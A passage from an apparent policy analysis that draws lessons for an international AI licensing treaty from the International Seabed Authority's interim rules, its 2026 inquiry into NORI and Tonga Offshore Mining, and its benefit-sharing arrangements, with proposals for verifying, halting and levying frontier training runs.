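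Chip sales are only a rough guide to danger. A treaty on AI could borrow from national laws instead of starting from nothing, but those laws take time as well. The European Union's AI Act took just over three years to go from proposal to law. Negotiators should therefore assume that an AI treaty's detailed rules will be late, and specify in the treaty what applies in the meantime.

### What should apply before the rules exist

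By default, nobody may mine the international seabed, so delay favours opponents of mining. The two-year rule puts pressure on them because a mine could be approved before the rules are finished. AI developers, by contrast, can already train models without an international licence, so delay favours them and the governments that support them. Copying paragraph 15 directly would reward them for stalling, so an AI version would have to threaten restrictions if the rules were late.

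| Design | What happens before the full rules exist | Who gains from delay | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prohibition | No large training runs | Opponents of frontier AI | Developers' home states may refuse to join |
| Default permission | Training continues as before | Developers | A dangerous model may arrive before the rules |
| Interim rules | Training continues under a short code | Nobody gains much | The short code may become permanent |
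| Expert-updated annexes | Experts change technical details without a new treaty | Whoever likes the current details | Experts may end up making political choices |
| Expiry dates | Rules or licences end unless renewed | Whoever prefers what comes next | One state may be able to prevent renewal |

Default prohibition has a precedent in December 1969, when developing countries pushed through a UN General Assembly resolution that froze claims to the deep seabed until states had agreed on a system for it. The freeze had little economic effect because no company was ready to mine. A freeze on all frontier training would stop an industry that already earns large revenues, and the states that host it would probably stay out of the treaty. Prohibition is easier to defend for runs far larger than any that outside testers have examined.

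Default permission is the simplest option to negotiate but also the most dangerous, because it would give developers an incentive to prolong the talks. It would be tolerable for small training runs, which most proposals already exempt.

Interim rules look like the best starting point. Paragraph 15 mentions rules that the Council has adopted provisionally, but the Council never adopted any for mining. For AI, an interim code of a few pages could require developers to give notice of large runs, secure the weights, admit outside testers and report serious incidents. States would agree on it as part of the treaty, so that it applied from the first day.

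The code could also limit new runs to twice the compute of the largest model that had passed outside tests. If computing power kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, developers would reach this limit in about nine months unless another model passed. They would then want the full rules finished, while opponents of AI could not get a complete ban by stalling. The factor of two is arbitrary, but it would be far better than no limit during the years the treaty body spent hiring staff.

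Annexes could hold details likely to go out of date, such as compute thresholds and lists of required tests. Experts would propose a change, and it would take effect after, say, 60 days unless half the council objected. Shipping treaties use a similar procedure, in which technical amendments enter into force on a fixed date unless enough states object. The treaty should limit how far experts can move a threshold at one time, because a large change would decide which companies need a licence. Relying on annexes could also delay difficult decisions. The Seabed Authority's Council has moved much of the difficult detail out of its regulations and into standards that it is still waiting for.

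If negotiators cannot reach consensus on the first full set of AI rules within six months, they should be able to adopt the rules by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the states hosting frontier developers. Those states would demand some protection of this kind, but no single one of them should be able to keep the interim rules in place forever.

Expiry dates would force governments to revisit rules that no longer fit. Hong argues that periodic revision should be an ordinary part of governing under uncertainty, since nobody writing a mining code can anticipate everything that mining would reveal. But the Authority's members have repeatedly put off a general review of the seabed system, partly because some want to finish the mining rules first. For AI, it would be safer to let the licences expire but keep the rules in force until the council replaces them. If the rules lapsed, a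 state that disliked them could bring back unlicensed training by blocking their renewal.

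## Inspection, non-compliance and contractors' lawsuits

The Authority's exploration rules are in force and give it considerable power over a company that has signed a contract. It uses the milder powers every year but is not known to have used the severe ones against a contractor.

### Powers over a contractor

The Authority supervises contractors mainly through their annual reports. Their contracts also oblige them to supply any further information the Secretary-General reasonably requires and to accept the Authority's control of their work. In a June 2026 court filing, the Authority also cited its right under Article 153 to inspect every installation contractors use in the Area (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Inspectors may board ships and read their logs after giving reasonable notice.

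| Power | Test or limit | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | The request must be reasonable | Annual reports every year, and extra questions in 2026 |
| Inspection | Reasonable notice | Apparently rare, if it has happened at all |
| Public naming | Poor answers to the Commission's concerns | Three companies in July 2025 |
| Formal warning | Must come before suspension or termination for violations | No known case |
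| Fine | Proportionate to the violation | No known case |
| Suspension or termination | Serious, persistent and wilful violations, or defiance of a final ruling | No known case |
| Emergency order | Needed to prevent serious harm to the marine environment | No known order against a contractor |

Under Article 18 of Annex III to the Convention, the Authority may suspend or terminate a contractor's rights only if the contractor has ignored warnings and committed "serious, persistent and wilful" violations of fundamental terms, or has disobeyed a final binding decision in a dispute. It may fine the contractor for lesser violations. It cannot carry out any of these sanctions until the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to go to court.

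The Council can issue emergency orders, and between its meetings the Secretary-General can take temporary measures for up to 90 days. In the best-known use of this temporary power, in late 2023, then Secretary-General Michael Lodge ordered Greenpeace protesters to keep their distance from a ship working for NORI.

The test for termination is hard to meet because a breach must be both persistent and wilful. A single deliberate breach may not qualify, however grave, and neither may a careless one that lasts for years. This is reasonable protection for a company that invests over decades, but it would make an AI licence far too hard to terminate, because one serious breach could let a dangerous model escape.

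The newest sanction is naming contractors. The Council asked for it in November 2022, and the Commission took until April 2024 to write the criteria. The procedure has three steps and lasts a calendar year. In July 2025 the Authority named UK Seabed Resources (for both of its contracts), Marawa Research and Exploration, and the Cook Islands Investment Corporation. The Commission had acknowledged that no treaty provision or regulation expressly allows it to name contractors solely for poor answers.

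The Authority's oversight depends on what contractors choose to report. Bosco and colleagues concluded that the Authority relied too heavily on the companies it regulates. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the African Group asked in July 2026 for standards on inspection and remote electronic monitoring to be ready before anyone applies to mine.

### The inquiry of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would ask the United States for permission to mine. The Council responded on 21 July by asking the Secretary-General to demand more information from contractors at risk of breaking their obligations. It also urged the Commission to look for breaches arising from "direct or indirect actions" outside the treaty system.

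The Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, wrote to all 21 contractors on 15 January 2026, asking them to report by 10 February whether anything had put them at risk of non-compliance. By 13 February all of them had replied that nothing had. This result was to be expected, because the request relied on contractors to report their own violations. NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining added that the request was unlawful, and NORI argued that the Secretary-General had no power to supervise contractors. The Commission considered these objections and found no basis for them.

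In March the Commission reported that two contractors needed "specific attention" for possible non-compliance. It did not name them, but a footnote in its report linked to The Metals Company's application on a US government website. The linked passage said the site overlapped the contract areas of NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining, and quoted an agreement in which Nauru promised not to oppose the company's American applications. The two contractors complained that anyone could now identify them. The Authority replied that the footnote concerned sponsoring states and that the document was already public. The reply is correct but not very convincing, since the passage mentioned no other contractors.

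On 16 March the Secretary-General sent each of them three questions from the Commission:

- Had it done or planned anything that might contribute to the appropriation of part of the Area outside the treaty?
- Had it done or planned anything inconsistent with its exclusive rights at its own site?
- Had such activities included sharing exploration data with outsiders?

The answers were due on 31 May. Three days after the letters, the Council stressed that the identification was a preliminary step and not a finding of non-compliance. It asked the Commission to ensure due process "at every stage", including a right to respond.

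Neither contractor answered the questions. In April the contractors asked what procedure the Commission would follow and what legal basis the questions had. The Commission's chair replied on 13 May that it was not in session and could only take a position collectively, but that the deadline still applied. The contractors gave notice of a dispute on 18 May and filed their cases on 5 June. On 22 June the Secretary-General offered them talks and an extension to 5 July, but they rejected the offer.

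The contractors were probably obliged to answer. Their contracts require them to supply information, and a company knows whether it has shared its data. But the Authority had nobody available to explain the questions before the deadline it had set, which gave the contractors a much better case than they would otherwise have had.

### The orders of 18 July

These were the first lawsuits that contractors had ever brought to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining asked it to suspend the inquiry and block any findings until it gave a final judgment. The Authority asked it to reject the requests and make the contractors pay the costs. The eleven judges unanimously did neither. ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) sets out the order in NORI's case, which required

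- the Authority to follow its legal framework, including due process, in both the inquiry and its handling of NORI's application to extend its contract;
- the Authority to explain the procedure and the questions, so that NORI could answer meaningfully and within a reasonable time;
- both sides to cooperate and avoid aggravating the dispute;
- both sides to report on their compliance by 31 August.

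The order for Tonga Offshore Mining was the same except that it did not mention an extension, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Provisional Measures Orders prescribed by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2026).

The main legal obstacle was Article 189 of the Convention, which bars the Chamber from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion or declaring the Authority's rules invalid. The Authority argued that choosing whom to question and what to ask was discretionary. The Chamber agreed that it could not second-guess such choices, but held that the Authority has no discretion over whether to observe due process.

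The Chamber then had to decide whether the matter was urgent. The Authority said that the inquiry was at an early stage, that any loss would be financial, and that it had already promised to respect the contractors' rights. The Chamber found these promises too general. It reasoned that if a company loses its chance to be heard while a decision is being made, it cannot ordinarily regain that chance afterwards, and that money may not make up for the loss.

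The judges did not decide whether the Authority had breached due process or whether either contractor had broken its contract. They found only that they appeared to have jurisdiction, so the Authority can still contest it. They also observed that a contractor has no independent title to the resources of the Area and may do only what the treaty system permits. That observation could help the Authority later.

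Both sides claimed victory. TMC (2026), as The Metals Company now calls itself, welcomed orders that protected its subsidiaries' rights. Greenpeace Canada (2026) described the same decision as a refusal to suspend the investigation. *Before Exploitation Begins* (Hong, 2026) gives a more balanced reading, in which the Authority keeps its supervisory role but must exercise it with procedural safeguards. In practice, the contractors gained time and an explanation, but the Authority could continue its investigation.

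The International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* emphasises that the orders do not prejudge the claims and says the Authority will continue to carry out its mandate. On 24 July the Council asked the Secretariat to prepare the compliance reports. It gave the Commission until the end of the second part of the 2027 session to provide the explanations, more than a year after the original questions. The merits were still undecided on 20 August, when EJIL: Talk! published *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

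### The extension of NORI's contract

NORI's 15-year contract was due to expire on 22 July 2026. In January, the company became the last of eight contractors to apply for a five-year extension. The Commission takes applications in the order it receives them, and in March it ran out of time after six. It left NORI's until July because the contract would still be in force then.

The lawsuit nearly upset this timetable. On 29 June the president of the Chamber told both sides to avoid anything that might hinder a later order. The Authority's lawyers took this to cover the extension, so the Commission stopped considering NORI's application. NORI had sued partly to protect its extension and now risked losing the contract through delay. NORI argued that the Authority's procedures kept a contract in force until the Council could decide. On 7 July the Commission resumed its review, reasoning that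 NORI wanted the extension and that letting the contract expire would probably cause another dispute.

The Council granted the extension on 20 July, two days after the Chamber's order and two days before the contract ran out. It did so because the Commission had recommended it under the ordinary criteria, and because the Authority had formally promised the Chamber to keep the extension separate from the inquiry. Brazil said that approval "constitutes no pronouncement whatsoever" on compliance. France, Germany and several others added that it would not limit any later action. Costa Rica and Chile wanted a contractor's compliance record to count in such decisions. Greenpeace said that the American applications by NORI's parent company drew on data from NORI's exploration.

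Refusing the extension because of an unfinished inquiry would have been hard to defend in court. But by granting it, the Council gave up a useful source of pressure. It could have refused an extension if NORI had failed to meet the criteria, but it can end the extended contract for misconduct only after warnings and proof of serious, persistent and wilful violations. An extension lasting only until the inquiry ended would have been a sensible compromise, if the rules allowed one.

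### Independence and means

NORI's complaint also drew on an old criticism of the Authority. In a 2018 report, the Secretary-General warned of "an inherent conflict of interest" when one body both approves contracts and enforces them. The Commission handles most of the approval and enforcement work. The Authority answered that it is not uncommon for one organ of an international organisation to have several separate functions, which is true, though few such organs award companies exclusive rights.

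U4's *Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority*, a study by an anti-corruption research centre, identifies several related problems:

- The Commission and the Finance Committee meet in private and publish only brief reports.
- Published decisions generally do not give reasons.
- In 2025, nine countries that held or sponsored contracts sat on the Assembly, the Council, the Commission and the Finance Committee at the same time.
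- In 2022 the Council's president was also the head of a contractor.

Nauru and Tonga have both sat on the Council during the inquiry into the companies they sponsor. U4 accepts that private meetings may protect experts from political pressure, but wants more openness about how the experts reach their conclusions. The Commission could publish its reasons and its members' interests without revealing who said what.

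Newspapers have made more serious allegations, including misuse of funds and undue favours to companies. The Secretariat has denied misconduct. U4 did not assess the allegations, but found no mechanism for investigating them independently.

Bosco and colleagues and U4 also worry that the Authority has a reason to favour mining, because mining revenue is eventually supposed to fund it. Its more immediate problem is unpaid member contributions. In July 2026 the Finance Committee reported that 49 members, more than a quarter of the total, were at least two years in arrears, and six of them had never paid anything. The revised budget proposal for 2027 and 2028 was $30.7 million, about 16 per cent more than for the previous two years, and France called even that increase excessive. Employees whom the Authority dismissed in January 2025 are also suing it.

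The committee also criticised unspent programme money, and suspected that the Secretariat had moved more money between parts of the budget than the rules allow. Canada noted that the auditors' review did not reflect the problems the committee had found, and many members supported exploring using the UN's own auditors in future. Carvalho denied that any transfer had exceeded the limit and cited the independent auditors' report. She also denied regrading permanent posts without the Assembly's approval.

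A whistle-blowing policy might expose such problems earlier. The Council discussed a draft in July, and delegates agreed that it should cover the whole organisation rather than appear only in the mining rules. Many wanted to ask the UN Ethics Office about handling complaints and protecting people from retaliation, while the African Group suggested an independent ethics office within the Authority. Mexico wanted safeguards against malicious accusations, and Germany wanted the policy to cover exploration as well as mining. The Council did not adopt the draft, so a contractor's scientist who saw colleagues leave bad results out of a report would still have no dedicated channel at the Authority for reporting it.

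### Checking a training run

Inspectors can see whether a seabed collector is working, but they can't easily tell what a data centre is computing by looking at it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistle-blowers. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

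| Evidence | What it could show | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | A site's total computing power | Whether some chips never entered the register |
| Power use | Whether the machines are busy | What they are computing |
| Site inspection | The number of machines and how they are connected | What happens between visits or at other sites |
| Developer's logs | Compute, data and test results for a declared run | Whether the logs are complete |
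| Whistle-blowers | Hidden runs and false records | Whether staff will speak, and whether they are right |

Inspectors would naturally start with chip inventories, since each chip can carry a serial number, but the inventories would need to be very accurate. One per cent of the computing power at Colossus 2 is equivalent to 11,000 H100s. At a third of their theoretical speed, those chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 32 days, so a small gap in the records could hide a run at the European Union's threshold. The same chips would need more than five years for the run of 6 × 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example. Inventories are therefore much more useful for detecting frontier runs than smaller ones.

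Power meters are cheap and hard to avoid. The 200,000 H100s in that example would draw about 140 megawatts at full load, before counting cooling and other equipment. The pattern of use might also help inspectors distinguish training from serving customers, because chips in a training run work in step and can pause together, while customer demand rises and falls over the day. But an operator could smooth the pattern with useless calculations, or mix training with other work. Inspectors could use meter readings to decide when to ask questions, but not to prove that a run was illegal.

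Logs could provide stronger evidence if inspectors could test them. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in 2023. During the run, the developer saves copies of the weights and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights, but inspectors can use it to detect any later change to the copy. They then repeat the training between randomly chosen pairs of consecutive copies and check whether they get the same result.

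Suppose a developer divided a run into 1,000 equal intervals and falsified 50 of them. Inspectors who repeated 60 intervals would have about a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false one. If the developer had falsified only 10, the chance would fall to 46 per cent. The check would use 6 per cent of the original compute, which in the example is 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the European threshold. Repeated calculations can also differ slightly for innocent reasons, so inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept.

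Checking a training run by repeating its calculations would also expose the training data and weights to whoever repeated them. Developers might accept this if the work took place on their own premises, on machines that both sides had examined. Inspectors could not use this method to find a run that a developer had never declared. To do that, they would have to account for nearly all of a site's computing time, including work for customers.

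Whistle-blowers may be the best protection against undeclared runs, because a large run needs engineers, operators and managers, some of whom will know its purpose. An AI licensing body should have a protected reporting channel from its first day, open to staff at both developers and data centres. The channel would work less well for a secret government project, whose staff could face prison for speaking.

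Any of these checks would take money and skilled people. At $2 an hour per chip, the Authority's proposed budget for an average year would cover renting the 200,000 chips for about 38 hours. Developers should pay for inspections through fixed fees, so that the licensing body's income does not depend on approving more runs. The staff who investigate breaches should also be separate from those who grant licences.

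### Halting a run and appealing

The Chamber treated the contractors' requests as urgent but took 43 days from filing to decision. The example run lasts 104 days. If its developer filed on day 61 with a court that took as long, the first ruling would come on the day the run ended. A contractor also has 60 days to challenge a notice of suspension or termination, and if it does, the sanction normally doesn't take effect until the court has ruled. Under an AI licence with the same rule, a developer could finish most of a dangerous run while its challenge was pending.

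AI licences should therefore reverse the sequence for halts, so that the developer stops first and appeals afterwards. A halt does limited harm because the developer can save the weights and resume later, and can often use the chips for something else in the meantime. If the chips stood idle, a three-day halt would cost about $29 million at the same rental price, a large sum, but one a frontier developer could afford. Fines and the permanent loss of a licence could still wait for a court, as they do at the Authority.

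A workable procedure might have four steps:

1. A duty officer, available at all hours, can halt a run for up to 72 hours on reasonable suspicion of serious danger or a serious breach.
2. A panel of three experts can extend the halt to 14 days, after giving the developer written reasons and hearing its answer.
3. A judge on permanent call rules on any appeal within five days, and can lift the halt or narrow it.
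4. Only the council can keep the run stopped for longer, and the developer can appeal again.

The time limits are rough, but someone would have to be available at each step. The dispute with NORI grew partly because the Commission could not answer a letter between sessions. Courts can act quickly. The Chamber's president issued his direction on the day NORI's request reached the registry, but he worded it so broadly that the Commission stopped work NORI wanted it to continue. An order to halt training should specify which calculations must stop, whether staff may still test the model, and who may move or copy the weights.

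The body should publish its rules of investigation before it grants the first licence. The rules should specify what notice a developer receives, how long it has to answer, and which evidence the body may withhold to protect an informant. Compensating developers for halts ordered without reasonable grounds would discourage officials from ordering halts carelessly. But developers should not receive compensation merely because a suspected danger turned out to be absent, or officials would hesitate when they most needed to act.

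The site operator would carry out the order, and the host country's police or electricity supplier could enforce it. OpenAI's 35-second halts show that the technical part can be quick. If the host government backed the developer, however, the international body could not shut down the run itself and could only ask other members to withhold chips or exclude the model from their markets. Neither would be likely to take effect before the run ended.

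## Sharing the benefits: reserved areas, royalties and the Enterprise

Under the Convention, mankind was to gain from seabed mining in three ways. Contractors would pay a share of their revenue to the Authority, which would distribute it among its members. Applicants would hand over surveyed sites for developing states to use. The Enterprise, the Authority's own company, would mine on everyone's behalf. There is no mining revenue to share yet, but companies have been exploring some of the handed-over sites since 2011.

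### Two sites from each applicant

The Authority was never going to have the ships to find good sites for itself, so the negotiators made applicants do it. Under Annex III to the Convention, this "site-banking" works as follows:

1. A company surveys an area large enough for two mines.
2. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and gives the Authority its data on both.
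3. The Authority chooses one part and keeps it as a reserved area.
4. The company applies its plan of work to the other part.

The applicant divides the area it proposes to mine into two parts, and the Authority chooses which one to reserve. This discourages the applicant from making one part worse, because it could be left with that part. The Enterprise has first refusal on each reserved area. If it declines, a developing state can apply, and so can a company that a developing state sponsors and effectively controls.

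Because sulphide and crust deposits are patchy and hard to value without drilling, applicants for them can instead offer the Enterprise at least 20 per cent of a future joint venture. The Enterprise would get half of this stake free, but would receive no profits on the other half until the applicant had recovered its investment. If the venture distributed $100 million a year, a 20 per cent stake would earn the Enterprise $10 million a year at first and $20 million later. The Enterprise could also buy another 30 per cent of the venture.

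An applicant that offers the Enterprise a stake instead of a reserved area avoids a second survey, and the Enterprise gains a partner that knows how to mine. However, the stake is worth nothing unless the applicant goes ahead with mining, whereas someone else can develop a reserved area.

### Foreign companies in reserved areas

NORI's four blocks and Tonga Offshore Mining's site all came from reserved areas. When Tonga Offshore Mining applied, it belonged to Nautilus Minerals, the Canadian company that had earlier owned NORI. UK Seabed Resources handed over a reserved area as part of its own application, then took a minority stake in Ocean Mineral Singapore, which won a contract for part of that area.

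Singapore qualified as a developing state, a term the Convention does not define. Cooper's *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a consultant's report for the Authority, lists Singapore's income per head as $57,679 and Germany's as $47,639.

Effective control matters even more in reserved areas, where a finding that a rich country controls the applicant could disqualify it rather than just require a second sponsor. NORI might fail this test today if control is defined in economic terms.

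Nauru and Tonga are better off with foreign partners than with reserved areas that go unused. But site-banking was supposed to give developing states a real part in the industry. A sponsor that collects fees while the engineers, data and profits stay abroad gains much less than the negotiators intended.

### The Enterprise before and after 1994

The 1982 terms would have given the Enterprise money and machinery as well as sites. The 1994 Agreement removed both guarantees.

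| | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | Contractors had to supply it on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it on the open market | The Enterprise buys it on the open market or obtains it through joint ventures, and the Authority can only ask contractors to help |
| **Money for the first mine** | Member states would lend half without interest and guarantee loans for the rest | Members need not finance any mine |
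| **First operations** | Alone or with partners | Joint ventures only |
| **Help for developing states** | Contractors had the same duty to supply technology for reserved areas | No duty to supply it |

Industrial states objected to funding a new competitor to their own companies. Each country would have lent in proportion to its contributions to the UN budget, of which the United States then paid a quarter. IGF's *System Of Payment For The Exploitation Of Mineral Resources In The Area* (2026), a presentation to the Council by an intergovernmental mining forum, includes an older estimate of $3.2 billion to build a mine and refinery. At that price, a country paying a quarter would have lent about $400 million without interest. The Enterprise would already have received surveyed sites free, and the country's companies would also have had to sell it their technology. Governments feared this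 would set a precedent for other industries, and some of the equipment had military uses.

Developing countries replied, correctly, that a public miner without capital or technology would exist only on paper. Compulsory technology transfer would probably have kept the leading companies away, but states could have dropped it and still given the Enterprise some money.

The Enterprise's first operations must now be joint ventures that follow "sound commercial principles". Russia and India told the Council in July 2026 that nobody had defined these principles, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). France thought some of the preparations were premature. Many delegates also worried about American mining applications that overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved areas. In August, the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern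 the Deep Ocean?* (2026) still listed the Enterprise as "in development".

### The proposed royalties

Under the 1982 terms, a contractor could choose to pay the Authority 5 per cent of the value of its processed metals, rising to 12 per cent after ten years. The 1994 Agreement scrapped these rates and required new ones within the range that mines on land pay. IGF modelled the system that negotiators now expect:

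- an annual reporting fee of $1 million and a fixed fee of $500,000;
- a royalty of 2.5 per cent of the value of the metal in the nodules, rising to 7.5 per cent after five years;
- a further 25 per cent of profits, from which the contractor deducts tax it has paid to its sponsoring state.

The royalty covers all the metal in a nodule, including what the refinery fails to recover. For NORI's main site, it would start at about 3.3 per cent of the value of the nodules themselves and later rise to at least 10 per cent.

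The profit share is meant to stop contractors from choosing a sponsor for its low taxes. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) recorded in March that delegates called this practice "forum shopping". A contractor that paid its sponsor little tax would owe the Authority more. Using subcontractors could weaken the measure because their profits fall outside the calculation, and IGF notes that The Metals Company plans to rely heavily on subcontractors. Four contractors, NORI, TOML, UKSR and GSR (2023), preferred a top-up based on the global minimum tax rules, which they thought would be easier to audit and harder to avoid.

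In IGF's main scenario for NORI's site, the Authority would get about 27 per cent of the project's pre-tax profit, the sponsoring state 19 per cent and shareholders 54 per cent. An additional royalty of 10 per cent for environmental damage would raise the combined public share from 46 to 77 per cent. Negotiators have not set that royalty, and setting it would force them to decide whether a mine that cannot pay for its damage should open.

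### One country's share

Nigeria's share of the revenue from a single mine can be estimated on these assumptions:

- The mine pays the Authority $100 million a year. Cooper cites a 2023 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that puts the average at $90–105 million.
- The Authority spends $13.5 million a year on administration, as it does now.
- It sets aside 25 per cent of the revenue for developing countries that mine the same metals on land. This percentage is illustrative, because states have not agreed on one.
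- It distributes the rest directly, using a formula that favours large and poor countries. Nigeria's share is 3.657 per cent.

This leaves $61.5 million, of which Nigeria would receive about $2.2 million a year, or roughly one cent per person. Fiji would get about $7,000.

NORI's site could pay much more. Cooper suggests $240–285 million a year at full production of 8.2 million dry tonnes of nodules. But IGF's figures imply an average of about 6.2 million tonnes a year over the mine's 19 years, which would reduce the average payment to around $200 million. Nigeria would then receive $5 million.

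In *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, a study commissioned by Greenpeace International, Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet assume that three mines open in 2028 and three more in 2031. After similar deductions, royalties of 2 and 6 per cent would leave $70 million a year to share in 2028–2030, $365 million a year in 2031–2035 and $709 million a year from 2036, in 2018 dollars.

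Their study also uses a newer formula, from a 2025 report to the Authority's Finance Committee, which takes account of countries' vulnerability. The table applies both formulas to the same $365 million:

| Country | Share in the Authority's published example | Yearly amount | Share in the Greenpeace study | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.66% | $13.3 million | 2.7% | $9.9 million |
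| Egypt | 1.38% | $5.0 million | 1.9% | $7.1 million |
| Brazil | 0.99% | $3.6 million | 3.3% | $12.2 million |
| Fiji | 0.012% | $42,000 | 0.1% | $354,000 |

The choice of formula more than triples Brazil's payment and multiplies Fiji's by eight. Raising the study's royalties to the rates in IGF's model would increase either payment by only about a quarter. Delegates from small countries should probably spend at least as much time on the formula as on the royalty.

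Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet emphasise that companies would keep 94 to 98 per cent of revenue in the first eight years. They acknowledge that this is before costs, but most of the money would pay for ships, fuel and refining, so the figure is a poor measure of fairness. IGF's division of profits is more informative. A first mine in 2028 also looks optimistic while the mining code is unfinished.

Their main point still holds, because the Marshall Islands would receive $11,000 a year in 2028–2030, compared with the $31 million a year it has earned from tuna fishing licences.

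A small state has good reason to sponsor a contractor rather than wait for its share of the common proceeds, because sponsorship pays far more. IGF's model includes a payment to Nauru of $1.20 per wet tonne from NORI's main site, which would exceed $7 million a year at average output, before any tax. Nauru's share as an ordinary member from all six mines in the Greenpeace study would never exceed $203,000 a year.

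### Compensation and the Common Heritage Fund

Metal from the seabed could lower the prices that countries mining on land receive for theirs. The 1994 Agreement removed the production limits that would have protected these countries, but still promised them economic assistance. The Authority would fund this from what remains of contractors' payments after covering its administrative costs.

Cooper cites a study that identified 13 developing countries likely to suffer most but did not estimate how much assistance they would need. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that in July 2026 the campaign group Oceans North told the Council about a model in which land-based producers lost $1.9 billion in a peak year. Even after 2036, a quarter of the Authority's revenue from the six mines would be $241 million, about 13 per cent of that loss. The percentage is rough because the two estimates come from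 different scenarios, but that alone does not explain such a large gap. Some developing countries could lose more from seabed mining than they gain.

Because direct payments would be so small, the Authority is considering a Common Heritage Fund. Cooper proposes dividing it into two parts. One would set a maximum allocation for each eligible state, available only if the state submitted a good project. The other would pay for joint training and research centres. The fund would probably achieve more than sending Fiji $7,000, but governments with few officials might struggle to write successful applications. Several delegations want the Authority to keep studying direct payments and other options, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded the same concern at the Assembly on 29 July.

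The rules on sharing benefits could also delay mining. *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* reports that the legal scholars Aline Jaeckel and Erik van Doorn think the Authority cannot lawfully approve a mine until the Assembly has adopted these rules. Unlike the mining rules, the sharing rules cannot apply provisionally. If the scholars are right, finishing the mining code would not be enough for mining to begin.

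### Charging for training runs

An AI licensing body could charge for a training run more easily than the Authority can charge for a mine, because it would already have measured the compute. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run in the earlier example, which used 200,000 chips for 104 days, would cost about $1 billion. A levy of 2.5 per cent would raise $25 million, and 20 such runs a year would raise $500 million. If Nigeria received the same 3.657 per cent share of that total, with no deductions, it would get about $18 million a year, eight times its income from one mine.

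A developer would owe the compute levy even if its model failed, and would owe nothing extra if the model earned a fortune. A charge on sales would track commercial success more closely. The Cali Fund, a recent precedent, asks companies that use digital data on genetic sequences to share their gains. The Convention on Biological Diversity's draft decision *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* reaffirms indicative rates of 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue. A developer with sales of $50 billion would pay $50 million at the revenue rate. But a company could keep disputing which sales came from a licensed model, so a levy on compute would be the better start.

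Auctioning compute permits would let developers' bids set the price. Christoph would cap the total compute available for high-stakes runs, let developers trade their permits, and spend the proceeds on auditors, testing facilities and other safety work in countries that lack them. This is a sensible use for modest sums, since eighteen million dollars would hardly affect Nigeria's public finances but could pay for a good testing institute.

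The body could also give some free permits to countries without frontier developers, and those countries could then sell them. This would resemble the way foreign companies use reserved areas, except that the sale would be public and the country would get the market price. The buyer would still need approval for its run.

### Reserved compute

Copying site-banking literally would require a developer to build two data centres and hand one over. Half of Colossus 2 would cost about $18 billion. A seabed applicant gives up much less, because it has surveyed the site but not built on it.

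A small share of computing time is more realistic. One per cent of the 200,000 chips in the example would rent for about $35 million a year. Researchers in poorer countries could use this time for medicine, local languages or safety tests.

Countries would have to use their reserved computing time promptly, because an unused hour on a chip cannot be recovered and the chip soon becomes outdated. A nodule field that nobody mines for 30 years, by contrast, still contains the same metal, and the blocks NORI explores lost nothing while they lay in reserve. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a fixed reserve of chips that began as 1 per cent of the total would amount to about 0.01 per cent after five years. The licensing body should therefore reserve a percentage of each developer's current capacity rather than particular machines. It would also need to help countries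 find people able to use the time, or the developers would get it back.

### Access to models or copies of them

Sharing access to finished models would cost developers less than almost any other benefit, because a developer keeps the model when it serves another user, whereas a mining contractor cannot sell a tonne of nodules it has given away.

The remaining cost is mostly computing time. A language model needs roughly two operations per weight to produce each token, so a model with 100 billion weights needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. An H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed could produce about 500 tokens a second, or a million words for around $1.50. A student who received 2,000 words a day would cost about $1.10 a year in chip time, not counting staff, networks or the processing of the student's questions. A larger frontier model might cost ten times as much or more, but a developer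 could still provide it cheaply to schools and clinics.

Access also leaves the developer and its government in control, as foreign users found when they lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A treaty could require notice before a withdrawal and guarantee a replacement for essential services, with an exception for urgent dangers. Even then, access would not give countries an industry of their own.

Sharing the weights would give them more independence, and is the closest AI equivalent of the compulsory technology transfer in the 1982 Convention. A university or ministry could adapt the model and keep using it after a political quarrel. But it could also remove the safeguards or have the file stolen, and every copy would need protection. The objection to sharing mining equipment was mainly commercial, while a model that can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons is dangerous in itself. States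 should share the weights only of models that outside testers consider safe to publish, and provide access to the rest through secure servers.

### A publicly owned developer

An AI version of the Enterprise could train models for everyone's benefit and focus on work that companies neglect. To compete at the frontier, it would need billions of dollars, staff with scarce skills and methods that its competitors keep secret. The history of the Enterprise suggests that states will not supply these just because a treaty creates the organisation.

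A joint venture would be cheaper. In return for a licence, a developer could give a public company a free 10 per cent interest in the profits from a model, just as sulphide applicants can offer the Enterprise a free interest. The public company would gain from a successful model without training it. But it would want the model released, so it should have no say in licensing.

A public laboratory that adapted existing models for poorer countries and developed safety tests would be a better start. It would need far less compute and would not add another competitor to the race. If members later wanted it to train frontier models, they should fund the training before announcing it, and the laboratory's runs should face the same review as everyone else's.

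### Whether revenue would bias the regulator

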